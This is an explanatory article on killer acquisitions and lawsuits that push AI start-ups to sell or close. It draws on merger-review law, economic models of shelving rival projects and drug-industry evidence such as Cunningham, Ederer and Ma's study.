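# Killer acquisitions and lawsuits that push AI start-ups to sell or close

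## What a killer acquisition is, and how a lawsuit can have the same effect

An established company can buy a young rival or sue it. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the AI start-up ROSS Intelligence in 2020 and bought another, Casetext, in 2023. Either move can leave customers with one fewer product, but it doesn't always, and much of the difficulty of the subject is telling when it does.

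A *killer acquisition* is a purchase that an established company, the *incumbent*, makes in order to stop the target's project and prevent future competition. An *entrant* is a young company that competes with the incumbent or may come to do so. An *overlap* exists when the entrant's project would compete with a product the incumbent already sells. The phrase "killer acquisition" comes from research on drug companies that first circulated in 2018. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimates that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the purchases in its sample were killer acquisitions.

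Their leading example is Questcor's purchase of the rights to a hormone drug. Questcor was the only US seller of Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. A synthetic competitor, Synacthen, was approved in Europe but had not reached the US market. In 2013 Questcor outbid other companies for the US development rights to Synacthen but did not develop the drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, alleged in a 2017 complaint that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly". Questcor's purchase and its failure to develop the drug are on record, but its motive is an allegation by the FTC.

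An observer can establish almost mechanically whether the buyer's and the target's drugs overlap. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a match in both the class of disease and the biological mechanism, and counted the buyer's unfinished projects as well as its drugs on sale. Overlap is harder to establish in software. *Start-ups, Killer Acquisitions and Merger Control* (2020), an OECD background paper for competition officials by the economist Chris Pike, points out that two apps can look unrelated to their users and still compete for the same advertisers. Products also change over time. A contributor to Competition Policy International, an antitrust publisher, notes that Instagram began as a photo-sharing app and Uber as a luxury car service.

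### Five outcomes for an entrant

An incumbent's purchase, hiring or lawsuit can leave an entrant in any of five situations:

- The incumbent buys the entrant and stops its project, as Questcor did with Synacthen.
- The incumbent buys the entrant and continues the project, as a separate product or as part of one of its own.
- The incumbent empties the entrant of its team. In a *licence-and-hire deal*, which the press often calls a "reverse acquihire", the incumbent licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company.
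- The incumbent sues, and the entrant closes.
- The incumbent sues, and the two settle on conditions that change the entrant's product. The entrant might pay for a licence, drop a feature or stop using certain data.

An acquisition that will end a project looks the same when announced as one that will expand its use, so an observer has to follow the project afterwards. Drug development leaves a public record of trials and milestones, which let Cunningham and colleagues track each project before and after it was sold. Software has no such record, so an observer has to check whether the product still accepts customers, whether new versions are released, and whether its functions appear in the buyer's own product.

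Even if a project stops after an acquisition, that alone is weak evidence that the buyer meant to remove a competitor. The project may have been failing already, and the buyer may have wanted only what it could salvage. A buyer of several projects may have kept the best and dropped the rest. Or it may have wanted the engineers, in which case the deal is an *acquihire*, a purchase made mainly to employ the target's staff. Evidence for these explanations includes how active the project was before the sale, whether the target had other projects, and where the staff and patents went. Many stopped projects would have stopped anyway, because start-ups often fail. According to the Competition Policy International article, venture capital firms usually expect losses on at least one investment in three, and some experts put the failure rate of start-ups near 75 percent.

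Motive is even harder to show, because careful buyers do not write it down. The OECD paper suggests that authorities look for indirect evidence. They can ask other potential buyers whether they wanted the target and what they would have done with it, read internal documents from before the deal, and look for signs that the buyer has no plan for the rival product it is about to own. If the purchase price exceeds what the target's expected earnings and real savings would justify, the excess may be the value to the buyer of not having to compete. A high price is weak evidence on its own, because a target with exclusive patents or a skilled negotiator can also get one.

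A count of closures or mergers would miss a company that has lost its team but still exists on paper, with a website and a few staff. Identifying such a case requires knowing how many people left and what the remaining company sells. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, describes how the founders of the chatbot developer Inflection AI and 70 of its employees left for Microsoft in March 2024. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, so for them the deal was roughly equivalent to a sale.

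Whether a lawsuit closed the entrant is a separate question from whether the incumbent was entitled to sue. Answering the first requires evidence of the entrant's finances before the filing, the cost of its defence, and whether investors or customers withdrew because of the case. Answering the second requires a ruling on the claim. An incumbent can close an entrant with a valid copyright claim, or with a hopeless one if the entrant runs out of money before the case is decided. Only a baseless suit brought to hurt a competitor through the litigation process itself counts as *sham litigation*, which loses the protection that antitrust law usually gives to people who go to court.

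A lawsuit that shuts down a start-up can affect customers the same way a killer acquisition does, because the product disappears in both cases. But a buyer pays the start-up's founders and investors and gets the technology, which it can then keep from everyone else. A plaintiff pays them nothing, and the engineers can take what they know to another company unless a court order or settlement prevents it. *Killing Innovation*, an article from the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, similarly distinguishes firms that use intellectual property rights to weaken a competitor from firms that buy a competing technology and shelve it.

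Settlements are the hardest of the five outcomes for outsiders to assess, because the parties often keep the terms secret. Outsiders can compare the product before and after a settlement, but they may not be able to tell whether the company removed a feature because the settlement required it or for ordinary business reasons.

### The narrow sense and the wide sense

Writers disagree about what counts as a "killer acquisition". Cunningham and colleagues introduced the narrow sense, in which the buyer discontinues the target's project. In the wide sense, the buyer removes a competitive constraint, whatever then happens to the product. The OECD paper illustrates the difference with a retailer that buys a nearby store. The retailer may buy it to close it, or to keep it open but stop it from undercutting the retailer's existing branch. Both reduce competition, but only the closure leaves shoppers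 with one fewer store.

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and kept it running, and it grew into a far broader service, so the purchase was not a killer acquisition in the narrow sense. It could be one in the wide sense. A review for the UK's competition authority, which the OECD paper cites, concluded that the purchase may have removed a challenger to Facebook from the market, though it had probably also made the service more efficient.

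Policymakers and lawyers often use "killer acquisition" broadly. The American Action Forum applies the phrase to purchases of small start-ups by large technology firms generally. *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues, 2026) extends it to deals for "small but highly valued targets", which would include many harmless purchases. Another law firm's note, Debevoise's *EU Publishes New Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026), applies it to any loss of rivalry in innovation, whether or not a product is withdrawn. The Brussels Times has not defined the phrase consistently. In April 2026, its article *EU drafts stricter merger rules to tackle 'killer acquisitions' and market power* defined it as a larger company's purchase of a smaller rival that could grow into a competitor. By December, *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and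 market power threats* (2026) was using it for a takeover in which the buyer may be seeking to shut down a rival's developing product.

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, keeps the narrow sense of "killer acquisition" and adds a related term. Its April 2026 draft guidelines, which the industry group ERT (2026) published with its own proposed edits, call a deal a killer acquisition when the target's project is dropped and a "reverse killer acquisition" when the buyer drops its own. A reverse killer acquisition is unrelated to a reverse acquihire. Pike has argued that some of the most controversial technology deals are better described as reverse killer acquisitions, or simply as cases of lost competition in which the product survived in a poorer form.

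From here on, "killer acquisition" has only the narrow sense, because anyone can eventually check whether a product was discontinued, whereas the wide sense depends on a guess about how the entrant would have grown alone. The narrow sense does leave out real harm. The Commission's draft points out that a merged company that brings the target's project to market will still set the price of both products, and has less reason to let them compete hard. According to the OECD paper, killer acquisitions are likely to be rarer than purchases that merely remove a future rival, so a low count of killer acquisitions is weak evidence of how common those other purchases are. When a purchase removes a *potential competitor*, meaning a company that does not yet compete in a market but could enter it, and the product survives, the harm is called a loss of potential competition.

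### What merger review does

Merger review is a competition authority's examination of a purchase, usually before the deal closes. In the United States, the law behind it, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Because of the word "may", a deal has to be likely, rather than certain, to harm competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*. An authority that opposes a deal must also explain how it would harm competition, an explanation lawyers call a *theory of harm*. A killer acquisition is one such theory, and the loss of a potential competitor is another.

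Companies must report deals above certain sizes to the authorities before closing, a step called *premerger notification*. For most reportable deals, according to the FTC, buyer and seller both file forms and then wait 30 days while either the FTC or the Department of Justice reviews the deal. If the agency needs more information, it sends a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies cannot close until they have largely complied and, typically, another 30 days have passed. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate conditions, or ask a federal court to halt the deal. Review happens before closing because a completed merger is hard to undo, though the agencies sometimes investigate deals that have already closed.

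The European Commission (2026) approves a merger if it would not significantly impede effective competition. If it would, the companies can offer changes to the deal, and the Commission may prohibit it if the changes fall short. Over the past ten years, the Commission approved more than 99 percent of the deals it reviewed, 95 percent of them without conditions, The Brussels Times reported. In December 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines, which apply from the start of 2027 and cover killer acquisitions for the first time.

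Merger review concerns the probable effect of one transaction, and the buyer need not be a monopolist. But in a case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law on monopolies, the government or a private plaintiff has to show that a company gained or kept a monopoly, or tried to, by unreasonable methods. Having a monopoly is legal in itself, and so is charging high prices. The FTC notes that courts give much weight to whether the company had a legitimate business reason for what it did.

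One purchase can fall under both merger law and monopoly law. When Illumina, which supplied about 80 percent of the world's advanced DNA sequencing systems, tried to buy its small rival Pacific Biosciences, the FTC alleged both that the merger would reduce competition and that Illumina was unlawfully protecting a monopoly. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2020 after US and British authorities opposed it. The FTC brought the Questcor case under monopoly law four years after the purchase, long after development of Synacthen had stopped.

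When an incumbent sues an entrant instead of buying it, there is no deal to notify and no waiting period, and no competition authority examines the likely effect in advance. An entrant that believes the suit is an abuse has to bring its own antitrust claim, usually against a much richer opponent.

### Why most start-ups end in a sale

Most start-ups that make money for their investors do so through a sale. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies that are hard to trade, and it has promised to return cash to its own backers within a fixed period, often about ten years. It therefore needs an "exit", a way to turn its shares into cash. One exit is to list the company on a stock exchange, but this suits few start-ups, because public investors want a business large enough to follow and a listing brings heavy fees and permanent disclosure duties. A company with a dozen engineers, one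 good program and hardly any revenue can't realistically list, but it can be worth a lot to a larger firm that already has the customers.

Some founders plan for this from the start. The American Action Forum repeats an account of AI start-ups that recruit from the best university programmes, publish research to build a reputation, raise modest sums and wait for a large company to notice the talent.

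Economists have traditionally seen such sales as a sensible division of labour, in which small companies invent and large ones manufacture, distribute and sell. Compass Lexecon (2025), an economic consultancy, calls them "exit mergers", defends them on that ground and warns that stricter merger control could suppress growth. A buyer may also have ordinary reasons to want a start-up. *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier), a study of 362 purchases by the five largest US technology companies between 2015 and 2023, lists the product, technology, users and staff, alongside the removal of a potential competitor.

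Neither a sale to an incumbent nor a high price is suspicious in itself. A deal warrants suspicion only when the two companies' work overlaps, the buyer has few other competitors, and a promising project stops soon after the sale. Even then, harm to society is not certain. Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect of killer acquisitions ambiguous, because the prospect of a buyout may lead people to start drug projects they otherwise would not. It may also steer them towards projects an incumbent would pay to stop.

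## Why an incumbent may pay for a rival's project and then stop it

An incumbent can profit from buying an entrant and shelving its project if the project would otherwise have reduced the incumbent's profit by more than the price of the entrant. Cunningham and colleagues use a three-stage model to work out when this happens. First, an incumbent decides whether to buy an entrant that has an unfinished project. Then whoever owns the project decides whether to pay for its development, which may fail. Finally, every company with a working product sets its prices and competes for customers.

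The entrant has nothing else to sell, so it develops the project if

(chance of success) × (its profit in competition) > development cost.

The incumbent already has a product, and the new one would take some of its customers. It counts only what the second product adds, so it develops the project if

(chance of success) × (extra profit from owning both products) > development cost.

In the model, if the products overlap at all, that extra profit is smaller than what the entrant would earn. At some development costs, therefore, the entrant would finish the project and the incumbent would drop it. (The full model also has a liquidation value, which is what an owner recovers by abandoning the project. It makes both owners readier to stop.)

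### A worked example

Suppose a project costs 10 to develop and has a 0.5 chance of success. The incumbent earns 100 if it is alone in the market, but if the entrant succeeds, each firm earns 40. A single owner of both products would earn 115. An abandoned project is worth nothing.

The entrant expects a profit of 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10, so it develops the project. If the incumbent owned the project, it would expect 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, so it would shelve it.

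Without a deal, the incumbent has an equal chance of earning 100 or 40, which averages 70. If it buys the project and shelves it, it keeps 100 for certain, so it will pay up to 30. The entrant will accept anything above 10. Any price between 10 and 30 leaves both companies better off, but customers lose a 50% chance of a second product and lower prices. A lawsuit, or anything else that worsens the entrant's prospects as an independent company, lowers the price it will accept.

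An incumbent gains less than a newcomer from the same new product (15 against 40 in the example) because the product replaces part of what the incumbent already earns. This *replacement effect* explains why the incumbent stops the project. The incumbent can afford to buy the project because it loses more from competition than the entrant gains (60 against 40), which is called the *efficiency effect*.

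The purchase is a killer acquisition only if the development cost is between 7.5 and 20. Above 20, even the entrant would give up the project, so the incumbent faces no threat. Below 7.5, the incumbent would develop the project too. At a cost of 5, for instance, it would pay up to 32.5 for an entrant that expects to earn 15, and then sell both products. The harm in that case would be a loss of potential competition.

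### Where the replacement effect comes from

The idea goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compares what two inventors would gain from making an existing product cheaper to produce. One is an outsider who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. If the cost saving is large enough, the outsider's royalties equal the whole profit that a monopolist would earn with the new method. The other inventor is an existing monopolist, which gains only the increase in its profit. If that profit would rise from 100 to 115, the invention is worth 115 to the outsider and 15 to the monopolist. Arrow proved that the monopolist also gains less than the outsider when the saving is small.

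Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's market, so his monopolist had no entrant to fear. When entry is possible, an incumbent may want an invention just to keep it from others. In a 1982 model by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, the incumbent does the research, wins the patent and leaves it unused. In the textbook chapter *Entry*, Rasmusen (2003) illustrates such "sleeping" inventions with the Romanoff Caviar Company. In 1976 Romanoff said that it had developed a synthetic caviar that would sell for a quarter of the usual price, but that it would launch the product in the United States only if the Soviet Union launched one first. Rasmusen adds that such claims are doubtful because everyone involved has strategic reasons for making them.

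Teh and Wang, in *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, argue that economists have stretched Arrow's result too far, because it concerns cheaper production and start-ups mostly make new products. A monopolist that owns both the old product and the new one can set their prices together, while an entrant has to compete with the old product. If that competition is fierce, the entrant may earn less than the monopolist would gain. Suppose competition left each company in the example with only 12, and development cost 5. The entrant would then expect 1 from the project and the incumbent 2.5, so the incumbent would have more reason to develop the product if it bought the start-up. The article came out of a research collaboration between Monash University's Digital Lab and Amazon, a frequent buyer of start-ups, though Teh and Wang state that the views are their own. Their objection is sound in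 theory, but whether it applies to a given deal depends on how hard the two products would compete.

### When the motive disappears

The table changes one feature of the worked example at a time. The fourth column multiplies the chance that the entrant succeeds by the profit the incumbent would then lose.

| Change to the example | Entrant expects from developing | Buyer expects from developing | Value to the buyer of keeping the product off the market | Outcome |
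|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −2.5 | 30 | Buyer shelves it |
| Several existing competitors: the incumbent earns 30 now, each company earns 25 after entry, an owner of both products earns 52 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Any owner develops it |
| No overlap: the old product earns 100 and the new one 40 in every case | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any owner develops it |
| Near-copy: each earns 15 in competition, an owner of both earns 101 | −2.5 | −9.5 | 0 | Nobody develops it, so there is no reason to buy |
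| The incumbent's patent expires at launch: the old product then earns nothing, the new one 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Any owner develops it |
| The buyer can develop it for 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 30 | Buyer develops it |

An incumbent that already has competitors has less reason to buy a rival's project and stop it, because the new product would take customers from every firm in the market and the incumbent would bear only part of the loss. Cunningham and colleagues see this as self-reinforcing, since more competition today makes killer acquisitions less attractive, which preserves future competition.

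In the model, the chance that somebody buys the entrant rises with the number of possible buyers. This happens even though each incumbent would rather let another pay, since all of them benefit when the entrant is removed. With more possible buyers, each is less likely to end up as the buyer, so it risks less by bidding. If the incumbents are equally good at development, the buyer is the one whose product is closest to the entrant's, because it has the most to lose.

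When the patent on an incumbent's existing product expires, cheap copies eliminate the product's profit, so the incumbent has nothing left to protect. The longer the patent has to run, the more projects an entrant would develop that the incumbent would not.

An incumbent may shelve a project even when it is more likely than the entrant to develop it successfully. If the incumbent has a 0.6 chance of success and the entrant has 0.5, the incumbent still expects 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1 from continuing, so it shelves the project. It would continue only if its chance of success were above two-thirds.

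### Entry for buyout

The discussion so far has taken the entrant's project as given, but the hope of selling to an incumbent may be why someone starts it. Rasmusen made this argument in *Entry for Buyout* (1988), three decades before the phrase "killer acquisition" appeared, and his textbook chapter gives a numerical example.

In a simple example, an incumbent has a monopoly. An entrant could build a plant for 300, but competition would lower the price so much that the plant would earn only 299 after running costs. The entrant would lose 1, so it stays out. If the incumbent can buy the plant instead of sharing the market, the purchase restores its monopoly and raises the two companies' joint earnings by 826. If they split that gain equally, the entrant receives 299 + 413 = 712 for a plant that cost 300, so it enters. The incumbent would like to deter entry by promising never to buy, but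 nobody would believe it, since buying is profitable once the plant exists.

Customers gain in this example because the incumbent ends up with more capacity than it would have built, sells more, and charges 55 instead of 60. Customers' gain is larger than the fall in industry profits. Rasmusen notes that this result depends on the chosen numbers, and that with other numbers the waste on unneeded plants would be larger than customers' gain.

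The result holds only if the entrant gets a share of the gain from the sale and there are few potential entrants. If there are many, buying one does the incumbent little good, so it offers a low price, which discourages anyone from entering first. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the entrant gets no share of the gain, because the buyer pays only what the project is worth to the entrant as an independent company. In the worked example, the price would then be 10, and the entrant would have no extra reason to start.

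Suppose instead that the two split the gain, so the price is 20, and that coming up with the project costs 15. A company that could never sell would expect only 10 and would not start. If it expects a buyout, it starts, and the incumbent then pays 20 and shelves the project, so customers get nothing. In Rasmusen's example, customers benefited only because the buyer used the second plant. A rise in the number of start-ups is therefore not evidence that killer acquisitions help customers, who benefit only if some of the extra projects are not shelved.

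### What a ban on buying start-ups would do

*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) models the effect of forbidding an incumbent from buying an entrant when both do research. In a simple version of the model, where each company chooses only how much to spend, the chance that at least one of them innovates is 11.75 percent with a ban. Without a ban, it is about 14.6 percent if the entrant captures the whole gain from a sale, and 11.62 percent if the incumbent does. A ban therefore lowers innovation a good deal in the first case. In the second, it raises innovation very slightly, because the incumbent then does more research of its own.

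That second result disappears in the main model. The companies choose among many research projects without knowing which one will work. If both find it, one of them gets the patent at random. The innovation may be *drastic*, meaning good enough to drive out the incumbent's product, or only good enough to compete with it. The incumbent buys the entrant only when the innovation is not drastic, because a drastic one gives its owner a monopoly anyway and a sale would add nothing.

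In this model, a ban on acquisitions never raises the chance of an innovation. The incumbent becomes more willing to work on the same projects as the entrant, since winning the patent is now its only way to keep the entrant out, but no more willing to try an approach that nobody else is trying. The entrant drops its most expensive projects because it can no longer sell.

The loss from a ban is certain for killer acquisitions, because the entrant funds the most expensive approaches. For purchases in which the buyer would launch the product, the loss can be zero if the innovation is worth a lot to the incumbent and little to the entrant, because the incumbent then funds the most expensive approaches whether or not it can buy the entrant. The case for a ban can therefore be clearer for some of these purchases than for killer acquisitions.

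Letina and colleagues do not conclude that authorities should allow killer acquisitions. Most of the innovations that a ban would prevent would never have reached customers anyway. If no project could be drastic, the incumbent would shelve every innovation the entrant made, and a ban would not harm customers. The argument against a ban therefore depends on the chance of a drastic innovation, and on the entrant having enough bargaining power that the prospect of a sale changes which projects it attempts.

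Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026), in *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, reach a different answer with a model of the whole US economy. In their model, taxing acquisitions reduces the number of start-ups, but incumbents invent more and a larger share of start-up ideas reach the market. The best policy is a tax high enough to cut acquisitions by more than half, which raises welfare as much as a 0.48 percent increase in consumption would. Banning only killer acquisitions yields almost no welfare gain. The disagreement with Letina and colleagues depends largely on whether an incumbent that can't buy ideas comes up with new ones or only pursues the entrant's.

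Letina and colleagues also examine milder policies, and the worked example gives a feel for them:

- *A tax on acquisitions.* The incumbent would pay up to 30 and the entrant needs 10, so only a tax above 200 percent of the price would stop the deal. A tax blocks deals mainly where the entrant would have earned a good profit alone, which are the ones most worth blocking.
- *A rule against shelving.* The incumbent would have to develop the project and lose 2.5 on it, but it would still pay up to 27.5 for the entrant. Customers would get the second product, though not a competing seller.
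- *Limits on how the buyer may use the technology.* These do nothing about killer acquisitions and can create new ones, since a buyer that can't use a technology fully may decide not to launch it.
- *Easier or less heavily taxed stock market listings.* This is the only one of the four that strengthens the incentive to innovate, because it raises the value of staying independent.

The prospect of a buyout can also discourage entry. In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales consider markets where switching takes effort and a product becomes more useful as more people join, as with social networks. Customers who expect the incumbent to buy the newcomer have less reason to switch early. The newcomer then attracts fewer users and is worth less, so investors may decline to fund it even though incumbents pay high prices for the start-ups they buy.

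Teh, Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*, give another reason a buyer may shelve a project. If a purchase reduces the threat of further entry, the buyer needs the technology it bought less and may leave it unused. In their analysis, the best policy for consumers may block some acquisitions but not all.

### Which assumptions fit AI

AI products improve from month to month, and investors often fund several start-ups to do the same task. Both facts weaken the case for shelving. Suppose there are three start-ups instead of one, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and each active company earns 40, 30 or 20 depending on whether one, two or three of them succeed. Removing one start-up is now worth about 11 to the incumbent, down from 30, and the start-up needs at least 5 to sell, down from 10. The gain the two can share falls from 20 to about 6, so the motive is weaker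 but still there. It would be weaker still if another start-up took the place of the one that left, or if the engineers who sold could found a new company the next year, but the model leaves out both possibilities.

Rapid improvement in AI weakens an incumbent's motive to shelve a rival's project, much as a patent close to expiry does. An incumbent whose product will be out of date within a year has little profit to protect and needs a successor, so it has more reason to build the start-up's technology into its own product than to shelve it. The shelving model fits better where the incumbent's profit depends on something lasting, such as exclusive data or customers who would find it hard to switch.

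Development cost matters too, since no owner shelves a project that costs nothing to finish. Training a large model is expensive, so a buyer might well stop partway through. A finished application that runs on another company's model costs much less to keep going, though it still needs computing power and staff. The worked example also assumes that the start-up can raise the money its project needs, which a small one may be unable to do. If it can't, it would not have become a competitor even without the purchase.

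The assumptions behind the ban result only partly fit AI. Letina and colleagues recommend their model of many projects for cases where the right approach is fundamentally uncertain, as it is in much AI research. But in their model only one approach works, and a patent gives its owner sole use of it. In AI, several methods often reach similar results, so buying one successful start-up does not give an incumbent control of the field. Cunningham and colleagues raise a related caution about technology generally, where patents protect less than they do for drugs and the skills of the staff matter more.

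Their model and Letina's also omit a motive that matters when several large companies compete. An incumbent may buy a start-up chiefly to keep its technology or engineers away from another incumbent. The purchase could be profitable even if the start-up posed no threat to the buyer's own product, and a search for overlap between the two companies would not reveal this motive.

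## What the evidence from the drug industry shows

The best evidence on killer acquisitions comes from drug development, where researchers can follow a project before and after an acquisition. To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company tests it in the laboratory, notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trying it on people, and then runs three phases of clinical trials. Each step is expensive, so a company that takes one is serious about the drug. Commercial databases record these steps for each project. They also list, from an early stage, the disease a drug should treat and its biological mechanism, so researchers can tell that two drugs would compete years before either goes on sale.

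### How Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tested the idea

Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. In 22 percent of cases, another company later bought the firm that had started the project. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own, meaning that they targeted the same disease through the same mechanism. A looser definition would have included products that don't compete, because patients may take two drugs that treat one disease in different ways.

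Companies seldom announce that they have given up on a drug. The database records a termination for only 14 percent of the projects, although earlier research implies that developers abandon more than 80 percent of drugs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of development in each year, such as a patent application or the registration of another trial. In an average year, only 19.9 percent of projects have any. Because a single year without such evidence means little, they tested whether these years become more common after a sale.

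Takeovers can slow research for many reasons, so comparing drugs sold to buyers with and without a competing product is more informative than comparing sold and unsold drugs. The main analysis compares each project with its own record before the sale and with projects of the same age, disease and mechanism. After a sale, a project had a 17.5 percent chance of development activity in a given year if the buyer had no competing product. If the buyer had one, the chance was 13.4 percent, which is 23.4 percent lower.

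The buyers seem to have stopped these projects outright instead of slowing them down. Most acquired drugs never show any activity again, whoever buys them. The share is about 71 percent when the buyer has no overlapping product and 14.9 percentage points higher when it has one. When Cunningham and colleagues left out the drugs with no further activity, the gap in activity between the two groups disappeared.

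Their model predicts that an incumbent has less reason to shelve a project if it already faces competitors or its own patent is about to expire. The evidence supports the prediction about competitors fairly well. In markets with few existing products (split at the median of two), overlapping projects were 36.3 percent less likely than other acquired projects to show activity. There was no detectable drop in more crowded markets, but the difference between the two kinds of market is significant only at the 10 percent level.

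The evidence on patents is weaker. In one version of the analysis, the drop in activity after a sale disappears if the buyer's patent has less than five years left. In the other, which adjusts more crudely for the drug's age, a patent close to expiry makes almost no difference. Both use a small sample, because the database links patents to only some of the buyers' drugs.

Overlap also helps predict which company buys a project. Cunningham and colleagues compared each real buyer with five randomly chosen companies that had made acquisitions before. A company whose products overlapped with the target's project was almost four times as likely to be the buyer as the baseline rate would suggest. When the comparison companies had as many drug projects as the real buyer, the estimated effect of overlap fell by more than two-thirds. Much of the first result seems to come from large companies having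 more products that could overlap.

### Deals just under the reporting threshold

Companies must report a purchase to the US government in advance if it exceeds certain size thresholds, which the government adjusts each year. Under the thresholds set in 2000, a deal under $50 million needed no report. A deal between $50 million and $200 million needed one only if both companies were large enough, and small drug developers usually weren't. A company could therefore normally buy a drug start-up for just under $200 million without a review.

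Cunningham and colleagues plotted the deals priced within 5 percent of that line. Overlapping deals cluster just below it, while the others show no such pattern. The drugs involved also fared differently on the two sides:

| Outcome by June 2017 | Deal just below the line | Deal just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |

Drugs bought for less might just be worse. "Killer Acquisitions" tested this by repeating the comparison around a made-up threshold based on $150 million, and found no significant difference between deals on either side.

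The clustering is strong evidence that some buyers of competing projects arranged their deals to avoid review. It is weaker evidence of what they planned to do with the drugs, because any review takes time and incurs legal fees, and a buyer with an overlap would expect a tougher review even if it planned to finish the drug. The outcomes in the table cover all acquired drugs near the review threshold, including those with no overlap. The groups also look small, since a single launch among 56 drugs would produce the 1.8 percent figure.

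### Where the 5.3 to 7.4 percent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues can't point to any particular purchase in their data and call it a killer. They work backwards from the gap in activity, by supposing that overlapping purchases are a mixture. Some are pure killers, after which the project has no chance of further development. The rest proceed like purchases without an overlap, at 17.5 percent a year. The mixture has to produce the 13.4 percent that they observed, so

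13.4% = (killer share × 0%) + (1 − killer share) × 17.5%.

An estimated 23.4 percent of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7 percent of all purchases, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 percent of the total. The upper estimate assumes that the harmless purchases would have proceeded at the same rate as unsold projects, 19.9 percent. A third calculation, which gets less attention, uses only the drugs that never show activity again.

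| Method | Killers among overlapping purchases | Killers among all purchases | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless purchases develop like other acquired drugs | 23.4% | 5.3% | 46 |
| Harmless purchases develop like unsold drugs | 32.7% | 7.4% | 63 |
| Extra drugs with no activity after the sale | 14.9% | 3.4% | 29 |

The range from 5.3 to 7.4 percent reflects the choice of baseline, and the statistical uncertainty is much wider. The gap between 17.5 and 13.4 percent is 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.9, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.8 points. With everything else held fixed, the corresponding interval for the lower estimate of 5.3 percent runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

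Cunningham and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. Some buyers that acquire a drug to kill it may do a little work on it first, and overlapping buyers' expertise should make the projects they acquire without intending to kill them more successful than average. Either would mean there are more killer acquisitions than the calculation finds. But the calculation also attributes the whole gap to killing, so it overstates the number if overlapping buyers have innocent reasons to stop more projects.

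"Killer Acquisitions" estimates what would happen if the authorities blocked every purchase of a drug project that overlaps with the buyer's own drugs, and those projects were then developed at the same rate as unsold ones. About 13 more projects a year would continue, a rise of 4.3 percent across the industry. The estimate leaves out how the hope of a sale affects whether anyone starts a project.

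### Innocent reasons for stopping a project

Cunningham and colleagues found that overlapping and other acquired projects developed at similar rates in the three years before the sale. Buyers also paid about the same for both, where the companies disclosed prices. If buyers had been salvaging companies that were already failing, the overlapping projects should have been slowing before the sale and should have sold for less.

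The gap in activity was larger, at 12.1 points, when the target had only one drug, though the estimate is imprecise. Buyers in those purchases can't have been picking the best of several projects. The check doesn't rule out that a buyer dropped the new drug because its own similar one looked better. That could be a sensible research decision, but it would still leave patients with one drug where there might have been two.

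Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that buyers wanted the science rather than the drug. The buyers' later drugs were no more similar in chemical structure to the acquired drug than their earlier drugs had been, and their later projects did not cite the acquired patents more often.

The buyer might instead have wanted the target's inventors, but only 22 percent of them went to work for the buyer. Those who did averaged 4.57 patents in the five years before the sale and 3.16 in the five years after, while the output of those who went elsewhere fell by less than 10 percent. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't tell which inventors had worked on the discontinued drug, which weakens this evidence.

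These checks leave one serious alternative explanation, set out in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a critique by the consultancy Economists Incorporated. A company that already has a similar drug knows the science, so it may recognise a hopeless project sooner than another buyer would. It could then drop more drugs early than other buyers and still bring as many to market. The consultancy accepts that the evidence is "strong suggestive, but not definitive".

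The difference between markets is the best evidence against buyers' expertise as the explanation for the extra terminations. An expert buyer should spot a hopeless drug as easily in a crowded market as in an empty one, yet the extra terminations appear only where the buyer has few competitors. That pattern fits the motive of protecting a profitable product better than it fits expertise, but the difference between markets is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

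### What happens to the inventors

Takeovers can damage research without anyone intending it. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 purchases of biotechnology companies between 1990 and 2010. They compared inventors whose company had just been sold with inventors whose company would be sold later, which is fairer than a comparison with companies that never attracted a buyer.

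Over the five years after a takeover, inventors at acquired firms were 13.5 percentage points more likely to have left than those in the comparison group, and 6.3 points more likely to have stopped patenting altogether. Patent output fell by about 14 percent, or about 35 percent when weighted by how often later patents cited them, and had not recovered after five years. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the takeover.

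Verginer and colleagues prefer the explanation that buyers struggle to judge unfamiliar research. Inventors who had patented almost exclusively for the target company lost a lot of output if they stayed, and did better if they moved to a third company. Apart from projects killed deliberately, they write, "we suspect that most of the disruption is involuntary". Patent records can't confirm this, because they don't show why an inventor left or why a project ended.

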